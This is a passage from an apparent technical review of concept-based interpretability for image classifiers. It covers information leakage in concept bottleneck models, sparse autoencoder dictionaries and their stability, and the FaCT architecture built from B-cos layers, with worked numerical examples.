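Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour in the knee model in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021). They trained models with only one of the ten concepts. Predicting severity from that concept's true value gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. Most of the information in the single score must therefore have been about something other than the concept. The errors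 of independent and sequential models were much closer to those obtained with true values.

Sequential training can still leak. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd from even handwritten digits using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", after removing every 4 and 5 from the data. The true concept values were then always zero, so they couldn't help to separate odd from even, but the model was 69% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. h had been trained without the odd and even labels, but its score for "is a 4" still varied with how much a digit resembled a 4, and g learned to use that variation.

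Accuracy doesn't reveal leakage. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) compared two models trained on artificial images, both of which predicted every concept and class correctly. When they replaced the predicted concept values with the true ones, one model lost no accuracy, but the other's fell to 67 percentage points below what a classifier trained on the true values could reach.

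To measure leakage directly, they compare what the predicted score and the true concept each reveal about the class:

leakage = (I(score; class) − I(concept; class)) / H(class)

I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H is the initial uncertainty about the class. Negative results count as zero. In the sparrow example, the true concepts give no information about the species and either score determines it completely, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this measure and the accuracy lost when concepts were corrected ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. Leakage was higher when λ was small and when the scores could contain more information than the yes/no labels they stood for.

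### Right concept, wrong part of the image

A concept score can also be accurate for the wrong reason. Margeloiu and colleagues made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each bird concept's score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the map for "leg colour" missed the leg. They cautioned that existing heatmap methods may not suit bottleneck models.

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, avoided this problem by changing the images themselves. They blacked out either the part that a concept refers to or an unrelated part, and measured how much the concept's score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed. On birds, the average change was 0.113 for the relevant part and 0.107 for an unrelated one. With a bird's tail covered, the model still predicted the tail's colour, apparently from the head and body. In photographs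 of everyday scenes, where the concepts were objects such as bowls and spoons, the changes were 0.144 for the relevant part and 0.095 for an unrelated one.

They also made artificial images in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes elsewhere. The concept predictors were perfectly accurate, but adversarial changes made only outside the relevant position could still move a score by at least 0.4 on average, and by over 0.9 in the deepest networks. Simply covering the relevant shape moved the score by 0.5, while covering another shape moved it by only 0.05. The networks therefore mostly used the right position when there were no adversarial changes, so the bird result is more worrying.

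The bird labels probably explain much of it. Koh and colleagues had cleaned up the noisy labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow received the label "black wings". A model that recognises the species can then predict all of that species' attributes, even for parts the photograph doesn't show. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) recommends labelling each image separately and marking a concept as present only when it is visible.

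More varied training data also helps. Raman and colleagues looked for pairs of images that had the same true value for one concept but differed in others, and measured the largest difference between the model's scores for the shared concept. The difference shrank as the training data included more combinations of concepts. In the artificial images, neither weight decay nor training on misleading images solved the problem without reducing accuracy.

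### What the remedies for leakage cost

The strictest remedy is to train the two parts independently and round the scores to 0 or 1. Rounding alone isn't enough, because it would turn the sparrow scores into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which still identify the species. Independent training prevents this because h never receives the species labels and g learns from true concepts that carry no information about them. The remedy lowers accuracy, which *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) attributes to the lack of communication between the two parts during training.

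A compromise is to treat the scores as probabilities, draw many random sets of zeros and ones from them, and average g's predictions over those sets. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) tests this as one of several options. In the sparrow example, the averaged prediction for the first species would be 51% instead of near certainty. Averaging keeps real uncertainty about a concept but makes tiny differences between scores much less useful.

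Even rounded concept scores can leak information if there are enough of them. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts, defined by random boundaries, captured a surprising amount of information about handwritten digits.

Another option is to add a side channel, a set of unnamed units that carry whatever the named concepts miss. This recovers accuracy, but Koh and colleagues warn that it prevents users from cleanly correcting a concept, because the side channel may carry information about the same concept. A side channel may also fail to stop leakage in the named scores. When Mahinpei and colleagues left one of three concepts unlabelled and added a free unit for it, that unit didn't reliably learn the missing concept, and the labelled units still leaked.

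Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having because real concept lists are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, an independently trained model was 47.6% accurate. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%, and correcting its named concepts improved it too. The important step was to penalise wrong class predictions made with all the named concepts set to their true values, which taught g to rely on those concepts where it could. For each species, the five largest weights in this model included on average 4.3 of the five concepts that mattered most to the independent model, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

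This is good evidence that a leaky model can be accurate and correctable, but weaker evidence that its explanations are adequate. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts, but explaining a model's predictions is different from explaining the right answers. The independent model's predictions, including its many mistakes, depend only on its 22 concept scores. The more accurate model also uses 500 unnamed units, so a list of its named concepts leaves out part of its calculation.

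### Bottlenecks without concept labels

Labelling every training image with concepts is expensive. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) avoids this by adding a bottleneck to a trained network. Each concept is represented by a vector in the network's activation space, and an image's score for that concept is the dot product of the vector with the image's activations. A new linear layer then predicts the class from these scores.

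The vectors can be CAVs or come from CLIP, a vision-language model trained to give a picture and its description similar vectors. CLIP's vector for the word "stripes" can represent the concept, so nobody has to collect striped images. If there are too few concepts, a residual variant adds a second prediction directly from the activations. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) notes that this preserves accuracy but weakens faithfulness to the bottleneck. For example, if the concepts contribute 2 to a logit of 5 and the residual contributes 3, the named concepts account for less than half of that logit.

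In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Oikarinen, Das and colleagues also automate the choice of concepts. The language model GPT-3 lists concepts for each class, and CLIP guides the training of a layer that converts an existing network's activations into concept scores. The final layer uses only a few concepts per class to keep explanations short.

Nobody checks these scores against the images, and some results suggest that their names matter little. Raman and colleagues found that masking the relevant part of a bird changed a label-free model's scores by 0.053, almost the same as masking an unrelated part (0.052). *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a test with shuffled concept labels, which should reduce accuracy to chance if a model depends on what its concepts mean. Accuracy fell to about chance for models with rounded scores but barely changed for the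 label-free model, so the label-free model's scores must identify the classes regardless of their names.

In the same tests, inserting the true concept values sharply lowered the label-free model's accuracy. This second result is harder to interpret because label-free scores aren't probabilities, and the true values may disrupt g simply by being on a different scale from the scores it was trained on.

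### Important concepts that are not in the image

Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Metrics and Benchmarks*, examined whether the concepts that a post-hoc bottleneck model uses in its explanations are present where they should be. They rebuilt the model on the bird dataset with a ResNet-18. Instead of CLIP vectors, they used CAVs, each trained on 100 images with the concept and 100 without it. The model was 59.1% accurate, close to the original result, while the network without a bottleneck was 75.4% accurate.

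Their first measure is the cosine similarity between a concept's weights for the 200 species and human ratings of how strongly each species has that concept. Many concepts scored far below 1, and "black eye" scored −0.63. The measure is questionable because a classifier's weights show what distinguishes the classes. For example, if two species both have black eyes, the classifier could give that concept weights of 0.5 and −0.5. The similarity with the ratings would then be 0, but the classifier may still work well.

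The other two measures concern individual images. For the first, Aysel and colleagues ranked concepts by their contribution, which is the concept's score times its weight for the predicted species, and checked whether the top-ranked concepts were labelled as present. For the second, they made a heatmap for each concept and checked whether its brightest region contained the centre of the right body part. This test covered the 89 concepts that could be matched to a body part.

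| | Top concept | Top three | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present, all test images | 49.3% | 44.3% | 41.2% |
| Present, correctly classified images | 55.4% | 49.1% | 45.8% |
| Right part in brightest twelfth of image | 13.3% | 13.5% | 12.9% |
| Right part in brightest quarter | 33.4% | 32.2% | 31.8% |
| Right part in brightest half | 59.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% |

The most important concept was therefore missing from about half of the images. For an American redstart, the most important concept was "white throat", although the bird's throat is black. The locations were only slightly more accurate than chance, since regions of these sizes placed at random would contain a given point 8%, 25% and 50% of the time. The heatmap for "grey leg" covered one bird's whole body, and the one for "blue crown" highlighted an area near a leg.

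Aysel and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to concepts that occur together. Hoofed animals also tend to have four legs and eat grass, so a classifier trained to detect hooves can succeed by detecting the other features. It may then report hooves in a picture that doesn't show them.

A second cause may be that the explanation lists concepts without their signs. When the researchers ranked concepts by score alone, the top concept was present in 84.3% of images, but the figure fell to 49.3% when they multiplied the scores by the weights. Concepts that most birds share may explain some of the first figure. But a concept with a negative score and a negative weight makes a positive contribution, so the model may be counting the *absence* of a white throat as evidence. The arithmetic would then be faithful, even though the listed concept, "white throat", is absent from the image.

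The study covers one dataset and one kind of post-hoc bottleneck. Aysel and colleagues expect a traditional model trained with labels for each image to do better. The location test also depends on heatmaps enlarged from a coarse grid, which can be inaccurate, as they were for ProtoPNet. The missing concepts are stronger evidence than the location results because that test doesn't use heatmaps.

### Giving each name visible examples

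*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a model designed to let users inspect what each concept means. A segmentation network first cuts the image into parts. The model compares each part with a set of learned prototypes, each with a picture and a list of concepts, and assigns the part the concepts of the prototypes it resembles. It then rounds the concept values to 0 or 1, and a final classifier predicts the class from them.

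Suppose a part matches one prototype with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, and their scores for "red" are 0.95 and 0.05, respectively. The part's score for "red" is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, which rounds to 1. A reader can see what "red" refers to in the model by looking at the pictures of all the prototypes labeled "red".

Two steps keep each prototype's picture accurate. The model computes the prototype's vector from the picture itself, so the vector can't contain anything that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each picture with the most similar part of a real image. Users can relabel a prototype that has the wrong concepts, delete one that shows a misleading background, or add their own. One such change can correct several concepts at once.

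Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to other leading bottleneck models. Their method still needs concept labels, from people or a vision-language model, and a segmentation network that finds useful parts. The network also still determines which parts resemble a prototype. Training rewards matches that look alike pixel by pixel, which should help, but users can inspect only the pictures, not the similarity measure. So Hoffmann and colleagues' objection to ProtoPNet, that patches can match without looking alike, also applies here.

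## Sparse autoencoders: one dictionary of concepts for all classes

A concept bottleneck model has one unit for each named concept, but in an ordinary network a single neuron (one entry in a layer's activations) often responds to several unrelated things. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach et al., 2025) describes neurons in CLIP that respond to objects as different as cellphones and rulers. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than the layer has neurons, so the concepts' directions in activation space have to overlap. A neuron's value then mixes every concept whose direction has a component along that neuron's axis.

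A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to recover the separate directions. Its encoder turns the activations a into a long list of codes z, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from a dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on:

z = ReLU(E(a − b))

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

Each code is the amount of one concept. E is the encoder's weight matrix, and b is a constant vector that the encoder subtracts and the decoder adds back. Training adjusts E, b and the dictionary to minimise

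‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large codes, which pushes most of them to zero. The TopK variant replaces the penalty with a fixed rule: it keeps the k largest codes for each input and sets the rest to zero.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, the dictionary has four concepts, and k = 2. To keep the arithmetic simple, let b be zero and let the encoder use the same directions as the decoder. For a part of a school-bus photograph with activations (2, 3, 0.1), the codes are:

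| Concept | Direction | Encoder output | Code after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Yellow | (0, 1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| Stripes | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.88 | 0 |
| Fur | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.12 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 2 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (0, 1, 0) = (2, 3, 0), with a squared error of 0.01. Yellow and stripes both raise the second neuron's activation, so that activation alone doesn't distinguish them, but the codes do. The encoder's output for stripes was high only because the stripes direction overlaps with yellow. Keeping the stripes code would have changed the reconstruction to (2, 4.13, 1.50).

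### Thousands of concepts and how people read them

A sparse autoencoder learns from the activations of all images together, so buses and vans can share one "wheel" concept. ICE and CRAFT instead apply NMF to one class at a time. Because a sparse autoencoder needs no list of classes, it also works on networks such as DINOv2, which learns general-purpose image features without labels.

Sparse autoencoders can also be trained on far more data and with far more concepts, because they train in small batches. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on over 250 million image patches per pass through ImageNet. With 2,000 concepts, a TopK autoencoder explained 89.5% of the variance in DINOv2's activations, compared with 67.4% for semi-NMF.

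The dictionaries in FaCT contain 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, far more than anyone would read. A user who wants to explain one prediction needs only the concepts active in that image, but still has to find out what each one means. One option is to name them automatically, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did with CLIP-Dissect. For each concept, it picks the English word whose CLIP similarity scores across a set of images best match the concept's activations on those images. In the basketball photograph that their network misclassified as volleyball, two concepts were named "balls" and "jerseys". But the concept for limbs was named "flexible" and the one for people in shirts "rugby", even though the researchers had picked the best of three suggestions for each.

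More often, people look at the images that activate a code most strongly. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, show that these images can leave a code's meaning ambiguous. Two of their codes responded to nearly the same regions of the same images, but one represented whether a pattern was present and the other how dense it was. The researchers told the two apart by raising and lowering each code and using a decoder to turn the altered activations back into an image.

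They also measured how much different kinds of evidence reveal about a code. A language model saw the evidence and two new, similar images, and had to choose the image that activated the code more. Guessing would be right half the time. For codes from DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the results were:

| Evidence about the code | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 59.0% | 74.1% |
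| Images with high activation | 64.3% | 74.7% |
| Images with high and low activation | 70.3% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus altered images | 71.4% | 76.2% |

Showing images that *don't* activate the code helped more than altering images did, and it is much easier. Even with all the evidence, the language model was often wrong, especially about birds, where differences between images are subtle.

### Measuring whether a code has a single meaning

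Pach and colleagues' MonoSemanticity score measures how similar the images that activate a code are to one another. A separate network, usually DINOv2, converts each image to a vector. The score is the average similarity between vectors over all pairs of images, with each pair weighted by the product of the code's activations for the two images.

Suppose a code's activations, rescaled to 0–1, are 1 and 0.8 for two photographs of parrots and 0.1 for a photograph of a ruler. The parrot photographs have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the ruler photograph. Multiplying the activations in each pair gives weights of 0.8 for the two parrots and 0.1 and 0.08 for the pairs with the ruler, so the score is (0.72 + 0.02 + 0.016) / 0.98 = 0.77. If the code responded equally to all three photographs, the score would drop to 0.43.

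In a study, 71 people chose which of two sets of images looked more focused on a single thing. Their choices matched the score 79% of the time, and 93.5% of the time when the two sets had very different scores.

In CLIP, the highest-scoring neuron in each layer tested scored 0.01. The best code in an autoencoder with no more codes than neurons scored between 0.57 and 0.86. With 64 times as many codes as neurons, the best code always scored 1.00. That result is less informative than the one at equal size, where about 90% of the codes scored higher than the original neurons. A larger dictionary has more chances to produce a high score, and a code that responds only to a few near-identical photographs would easily get one. Typical scores rose until the dictionary was four times as large as the layer and then fell.

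Stricter sparsity also raised the scores but made the reconstruction worse. The codes explained 74.9% of the variance in the activations with k = 50, 66.8% with k = 20, and 31.3% with k = 1. A dictionary of very clear concepts may therefore leave out most of what the layer contains.

The score also depends on the network used to compare the images. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) notes that these networks differ in how strongly their vectors cluster around a common direction, which affects how similar any two images appear. It proposes a measure based on the autoencoder's own activations instead.

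In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched codes to attributes labelled by humans. They then created pairs of images that differed in only one attribute, such as a bird with a plain belly and the same bird with a striped one. The codes matched to "striped belly" should switch on for the second image. Larger dictionaries matched the labels better but often responded less reliably to the change, so the researchers recommend moderate sizes. Their two measures were also the only ones they tested that reliably distinguished trained autoencoders from untrained ones. A good score on the other measures may therefore have little to do with what the autoencoder has learned.

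### Codes that split or absorb one another

Klotz and colleagues allow several codes to match one attribute because autoencoders often split a concept. "Striped belly", for instance, may become one code for stripes and another for the belly. Two concepts that usually occur together can also merge into one code.

Absorption, which is harder to notice, occurs when a general code stops responding in cases that a more specific code covers. Suppose almost every picture of a school bus shows its wheels. The autoencoder could use one code for "school bus" and another for "wheel", but a single code for "school bus with wheels" represents the same content with fewer active codes, so training favours it. The "wheel" code may then respond to lorries and bicycles but not to school buses. A user who saw that the wheel code was zero for a school bus would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't detected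 the wheels.

*C²R* (2026) attributes both splitting and absorption to the loss treating each input separately, which means it doesn't reward using the same codes for the same concept in different inputs. It adds a penalty for using inconsistent codes. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the network's behaviour. The autoencoder may therefore divide up a general category just to save codes, even though the network uses that category.

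Matryoshka autoencoders arrange the codes in nested groups, and each group has to rebuild the activations by itself. This should preserve general concepts, because the smallest group has too few codes for specific ones. In Pach and colleagues' tests, the best codes in these autoencoders were clearer than those in ordinary ones of the same size, but the autoencoders explained 2 or 3 percentage points less of the variance.

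### Dead and always-active codes

Some codes never activate for any input, and these dead codes make the dictionary smaller than it appears. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on many networks in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*. They could avoid dead codes in every language model they tried, but for many vision models, even the best settings left most codes dead.

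They trace the problem to neurons that have a large, nearly constant value for every input. Suppose one neuron is always about 1,000, while the others vary by about 1. If a code's initial encoder weight for that neuron is −0.01, the neuron lowers the code's value by 10 for every image. ReLU then sets the code to zero, and it tends to stay at zero because an inactive code receives no training signal. If the weight is 0.01 instead, the code is active for every image. With TopK, these always-active codes also take the places of codes that would depend on the image's content.

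Across 454 combinations of network and layer, the size of the average activation relative to its variation strongly predicted how many codes were dead at the start. Subtracting the average activation before training removed this cause in every network tested. For DINOv3, the subtraction also produced codes with clearer single meanings. The number of dead codes therefore depends heavily on data preparation and settings, and Fel and colleagues report no dead codes for their TopK autoencoder on DINOv2.

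FaCT can't use this remedy because its contributions add up exactly only if the autoencoder has no constant terms. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found both dead codes and codes that were active for more than 60% of the data. They suspect that these frequently active codes represent the average activation, and they preferred versions of the autoencoder with fewer of them. A few codes in the earlier layers were active for every image, and deleting them sharply reduced accuracy, so a code can strongly affect the output even when its presence gives a user no information about a particular image.

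Codes that activate often may still reflect something real in the network. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) removed the directions of these codes from a language model's activations and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder had far fewer often-active codes, which suggests that they come from the activations rather than from the training procedure.

### Two trainings, two dictionaries

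Training an autoencoder twice from different random weights can produce two different dictionaries. To measure the difference, Fel and colleagues pair each direction in one dictionary with a direction in the other, choosing the pairs that give the highest average cosine similarity, and use that average as the stability score.

For example, suppose one run produces wheel = (1, 0) and yellow = (0, 1), and another produces (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0). The best pairing matches wheel with (1, 0), for a similarity of 1, and yellow with (0.6, 0.8), for a similarity of 0.8. The stability score is their average, 0.9.

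Fel and colleagues trained each method four times on DINOv2 with different random seeds:

| Method | Variance explained | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| TopK autoencoder | 89.5% | 0.542 |
| Autoencoder with a penalty on the codes | 83.9% | 0.710 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89.3% | 0.927 |

They suggest, as a rough interpretation, that a score near 0.5 means half of the concepts reappear and the other half are new. The average alone can't establish this, because it would be the same if every direction had moved by 60 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.5.

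For language models, Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, looked at the individual similarities and did find two groups, one of close matches and one of poor ones. They counted a concept as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of a single concept in the other run. Two runs shared 42% of their concepts in a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% in Llama 3 8B, where the dictionary was four times as large. When they trained nine autoencoders on Pythia, about 35% of the concepts in each appeared in none of the others. Runs shared fewer concepts when the dictionaries were larger and more when training was longer.

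Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report higher stability for FaCT's autoencoders, with scores of 0.76 for an earlier layer of the convolutional classifier DenseNet-121 and 0.70 for a late one. They compared runs with k = 8, 16 and 32, not runs with different random seeds. A dictionary that changes little with k could still change with the seed, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.542 for DINOv2. Even with a score of 0.70, many concepts could lack a close match.

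### The archetypal autoencoder

Fel and colleagues' archetypal autoencoder doesn't allow the dictionary directions to point just anywhere. Each one has to be a weighted average of real activations, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1:

D = WA

Each row of A is the activation vector of one image patch, each row of W is a set of weights on those vectors, and each row of D is the resulting direction. Suppose A has only two rows, (4, 0, 2) and (0, 4, 4). Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (3, 1, 2.5), but no permitted weights give a direction with a negative entry. The constraint keeps concepts close to activations the network has produced.

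With hundreds of millions of patches, W would be far too large, so Fel and colleagues replace A with 32,000 cluster centres found by k-means. A relaxed version lets each direction move a short distance from the weighted average. This version explained almost as much variance as the ordinary TopK autoencoder and had a stability of 0.927.

They also made collages of four objects and checked whether a single code could detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, accuracy was 94% for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder and 81% for the TopK one.

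Brzozowski and Chung (*Ablating Archetypes*, 2026) dispute the explanation for this stability. Every run of the archetypal autoencoder starts with the same k-means centres as its dictionary, while each run of the ordinary autoencoder starts from different random directions. The archetypal dictionaries may therefore agree after training only because they started out identical and changed little.

To test this, they gave an ordinary autoencoder the same fixed start. They used DINOv2 activations from images of rabbits and measured the distance between runs, which is 1 minus the stability score:

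| Autoencoder | Distance between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal, fixed start | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary, fixed start | 0.068 | 57.0% |

With the fixed start alone, the ordinary autoencoder was more stable than the archetypal one. When Brzozowski and Chung also started the archetypal autoencoder from random weights in a language model, its runs became more alike during training, but about half as fast as the ordinary autoencoder's.

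This is strong evidence that the published comparison gave the archetypal autoencoder an unfair advantage. It is weaker evidence that the constraint never helps, because the image test used a single class, the random-start test used one layer of one language model, and neither covered other settings. The criticism also doesn't address the collage results. A fixed start is still useful for getting the same concepts each time, but this consistency doesn't show that the concepts belong to the network, since any method will give the same results if nothing important varies between runs.

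*Aligned Training* (2026), also by Brzozowski and Chung, instead ties each code's encoder weights to its dictionary direction. In a language model, this made runs with different random starts agree more.

### Whether several dictionaries can be right

Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a complete list of the features the model uses. If the network had one true set of concepts and autoencoders could find it, different runs should give nearly the same result. Many concepts found in only one run were also easy to interpret, so convincing example images are poor evidence that another run would find the same concept.

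But different dictionaries may also describe the same structure. Suppose a network represents hue as a direction in a plane, with red, yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta 60 degrees apart. One run finds red, green and blue, and another finds yellow, cyan and magenta. Either dictionary can rebuild every hue from at most two codes. Yet the closest directions in the two dictionaries have a similarity of 0.5, so they share no concepts by Paulo and Belrose's threshold. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a concept with several dimensions can have several valid sets of directions.

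Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence of this in the language model GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders and measured how often each concept reappeared in other runs, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7. On average, concepts reappeared about 75% of the time, but most reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable concepts lay in a part of activation space that was much the same in every run, although each run divided it up differently. Removing them affected the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable concepts, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

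These results make instability less worrying for GPT-2, but they may not hold for image classifiers. Equally accurate dictionaries can also differ in how helpful they are to a reader. In the hue example, one explanation of a school bus would mention "yellow" and the other "red" and "green". Both could account for the same part of the logit, but the second would suggest colours that aren't in the picture.

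A user can check whether a concept is stable by training several autoencoders from different random starts and seeing if it reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the concepts that reappeared most often, and it reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one. A single run may also help predict which concepts will reappear. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) made this prediction from six statistics. Given one stable and one unstable concept, the prediction ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, compared with 61% when it used only how often each concept was active.

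## FaCT: a network whose concept contributions add up to its output

When a sparse autoencoder is used to explain a network, the network usually still makes its prediction from the original activations, which the autoencoder's codes only approximate. The user then needs other methods to estimate how much each code matters and which pixels it depends on. FaCT (Faithful Concept Traces) avoids these approximations by placing the autoencoder inside the classifier, so that every prediction is computed from the codes. The rest of the classifier consists of B-cos layers, whose outputs split exactly into contributions from their inputs.

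### A layer that multiplies its input by a matrix

*B-cos Networks* (2022) introduced these layers as a replacement for the weighted sums in an ordinary network. For an input x, a neuron with weights w of length 1 computes

output = (w · x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B − 1)

The first factor is the ordinary weighted sum. The second depends on the angle between the input and the weights, and shrinks the output when they point in different directions. B sets the strength of this effect and is usually 2.

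Suppose the input is (3, 4), which has length 5. A neuron with weights (1, 0) has a weighted sum of 3 and a cosine of 3/5 = 0.6, so its output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8. A neuron with weights (0, 1) has an output of 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. No neuron's output can exceed 5, the length of the input, and it reaches 5 only when the neuron's weights point in the same direction as the input.

The cosines can also be combined with the weights. The first neuron then has the weights (0.6, 0) and the second has (0, 0.8), and the layer multiplies its input by a matrix with these two rows:

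a = W(x) x

The matrix changes with the input because the cosines do, but it is fixed for any one input. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026) call this property dynamic linearity in *B-cos GNNs* and use it to build explainable networks for graphs such as molecules.

A second layer does the same to the output of the first:

a₂ = W₂(a₁) a₁ = W₂(a₁) W₁(x) x

The product of two matrices is another matrix, and x determines a₁, so the two layers together multiply x by a single matrix that depends only on x. The same is true with more layers. A pixel's contribution to an output is the pixel's value times the matrix entry for that pixel and output, and these contributions add up to the output.

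Ordinary ReLU networks also have such an exact matrix if one ignores their constants, because ReLU multiplies each number by 1 or 0. That matrix is usually hard for a person to interpret, though, and a B-cos network's is easier. A B-cos network can only produce a high logit if its weights align with the input, so training makes the weights resemble the patterns they respond to.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) tested this in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* with grids of nine photographs, each from a different class. They measured what share of the positive contribution to a class's logit came from the photograph of that class. The share was 92% for a B-cos DenseNet-121, compared with 11% for an even spread. Integrated Gradients, a common heatmap method, reached about 51% on the same network and 23% on an ordinary DenseNet-121.

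B-cos networks also need a different image encoding. A black pixel is normally three zeros, so it would contribute nothing to a weighted sum of pixel values. B-cos networks therefore take six values per pixel: the amounts of red, green and blue, and 1 minus each amount.

### The two sums

FaCT cuts a B-cos network at one layer and inserts a TopK autoencoder there. At each location p, it rebuilds the activations from the code zᵢₚ and the direction dᵢ of each concept i:

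âₚ = z₁ₚd₁ + z₂ₚd₂ + …

The later layers receive only these rebuilt activations. Because they are B-cos layers, they multiply the activations by a matrix, which gives each class a weight vector gₚ for every location. The class's logit is therefore

logit = Σₚ gₚ · âₚ = Σᵢ Σₚ zᵢₚ (gₚ · dᵢ)

For each concept i, the sum over locations is that concept's contribution, and the contributions of all the concepts add up to the logit.

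The second sum connects the concepts to the pixels. The encoder multiplies the activations by a matrix, and ReLU and the TopK rule then multiply each result by 1 or 0. The layers before the autoencoder also multiply the pixels by a matrix. A concept's total activation zᵢ, added up over all locations, is therefore a weighted sum of the pixel values:

zᵢ = mᵢ₁x₁ + mᵢ₂x₂ + …

The weights m again depend on the image. Multiplying each weight by its pixel value gives a map of the pixels responsible for the concept, without enlarging a coarse grid as ProtoPNet does.

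As an example of both sums, suppose the input (3, 4) is a picture with two pixels, one on a bus's tyre and one on its yellow side panel. The first layer gives the activations (1.8, 3.2), as above. The autoencoder has two concepts, wheel with direction (1, 0) and yellow with direction (0, 1). The final school-bus neuron has weights (0.6, 0.8).

| Concept | Encoder weights | From the tyre pixel | From the panel pixel | Code | School-bus weight | Contribution to the logit |
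|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | (1, 0) | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 1.08 |
| Yellow | (−0.8, 1.2) | −1.44 | 3.84 | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.92 |

The rebuilt activations are (1.8, 2.4). They point in the same direction as the school-bus weights, so the cosine is 1 and the logit is 1.08 + 1.92 = 3.

In Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' school-bus photograph, the "yellow" concept, which supplies 4.3% of the logit, comes from an early layer, and "wheel" comes from a late one. The concepts in each layer account for the whole logit, so percentages from different layers overlap and shouldn't be added together. The method can also divide a late concept's activation among earlier concepts. In this photograph, an early concept for curves supplies 2.9% of the activation of "wheel".

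### Why the layers have no constants

Most layers in an ordinary network add a constant, called a bias term, to each weighted sum. If the first layer in the example added 0.5 to its second activation, the result would be 3.7, but the pixels would still account for only 3.2. After many layers, the output would be W(x)x + b(x), where b(x) is the combined effect of all the constants and differs from image to image.

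One could report b(x) separately, but it may decide the prediction. Böhle and colleagues trained versions of a small network with bias terms to sort photographs into ten classes. In some, b(x) accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits.

The constant vector in a standard sparse autoencoder causes the same problem. If the encoder subtracted it, part of the code could not be attributed to any pixel, and if the decoder added it back, part of the logit could not be attributed to any concept. FaCT's autoencoder therefore omits this vector.

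Two constants remain in the networks FaCT uses. Before converting logits to probabilities, a B-cos network adds the same number to each of them, about −6.9 for 1,000 classes, which doesn't change which class scores highest. Vision transformers also add a vector to each image patch to mark its position, and Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the pixel contributions incomplete. In FaCT's transformer version, the sum of the pixel contributions should therefore have a small gap, but the sum of the concept contributions is still exact because the position vectors are added before the concepts are computed.

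### Training, accuracy and cost

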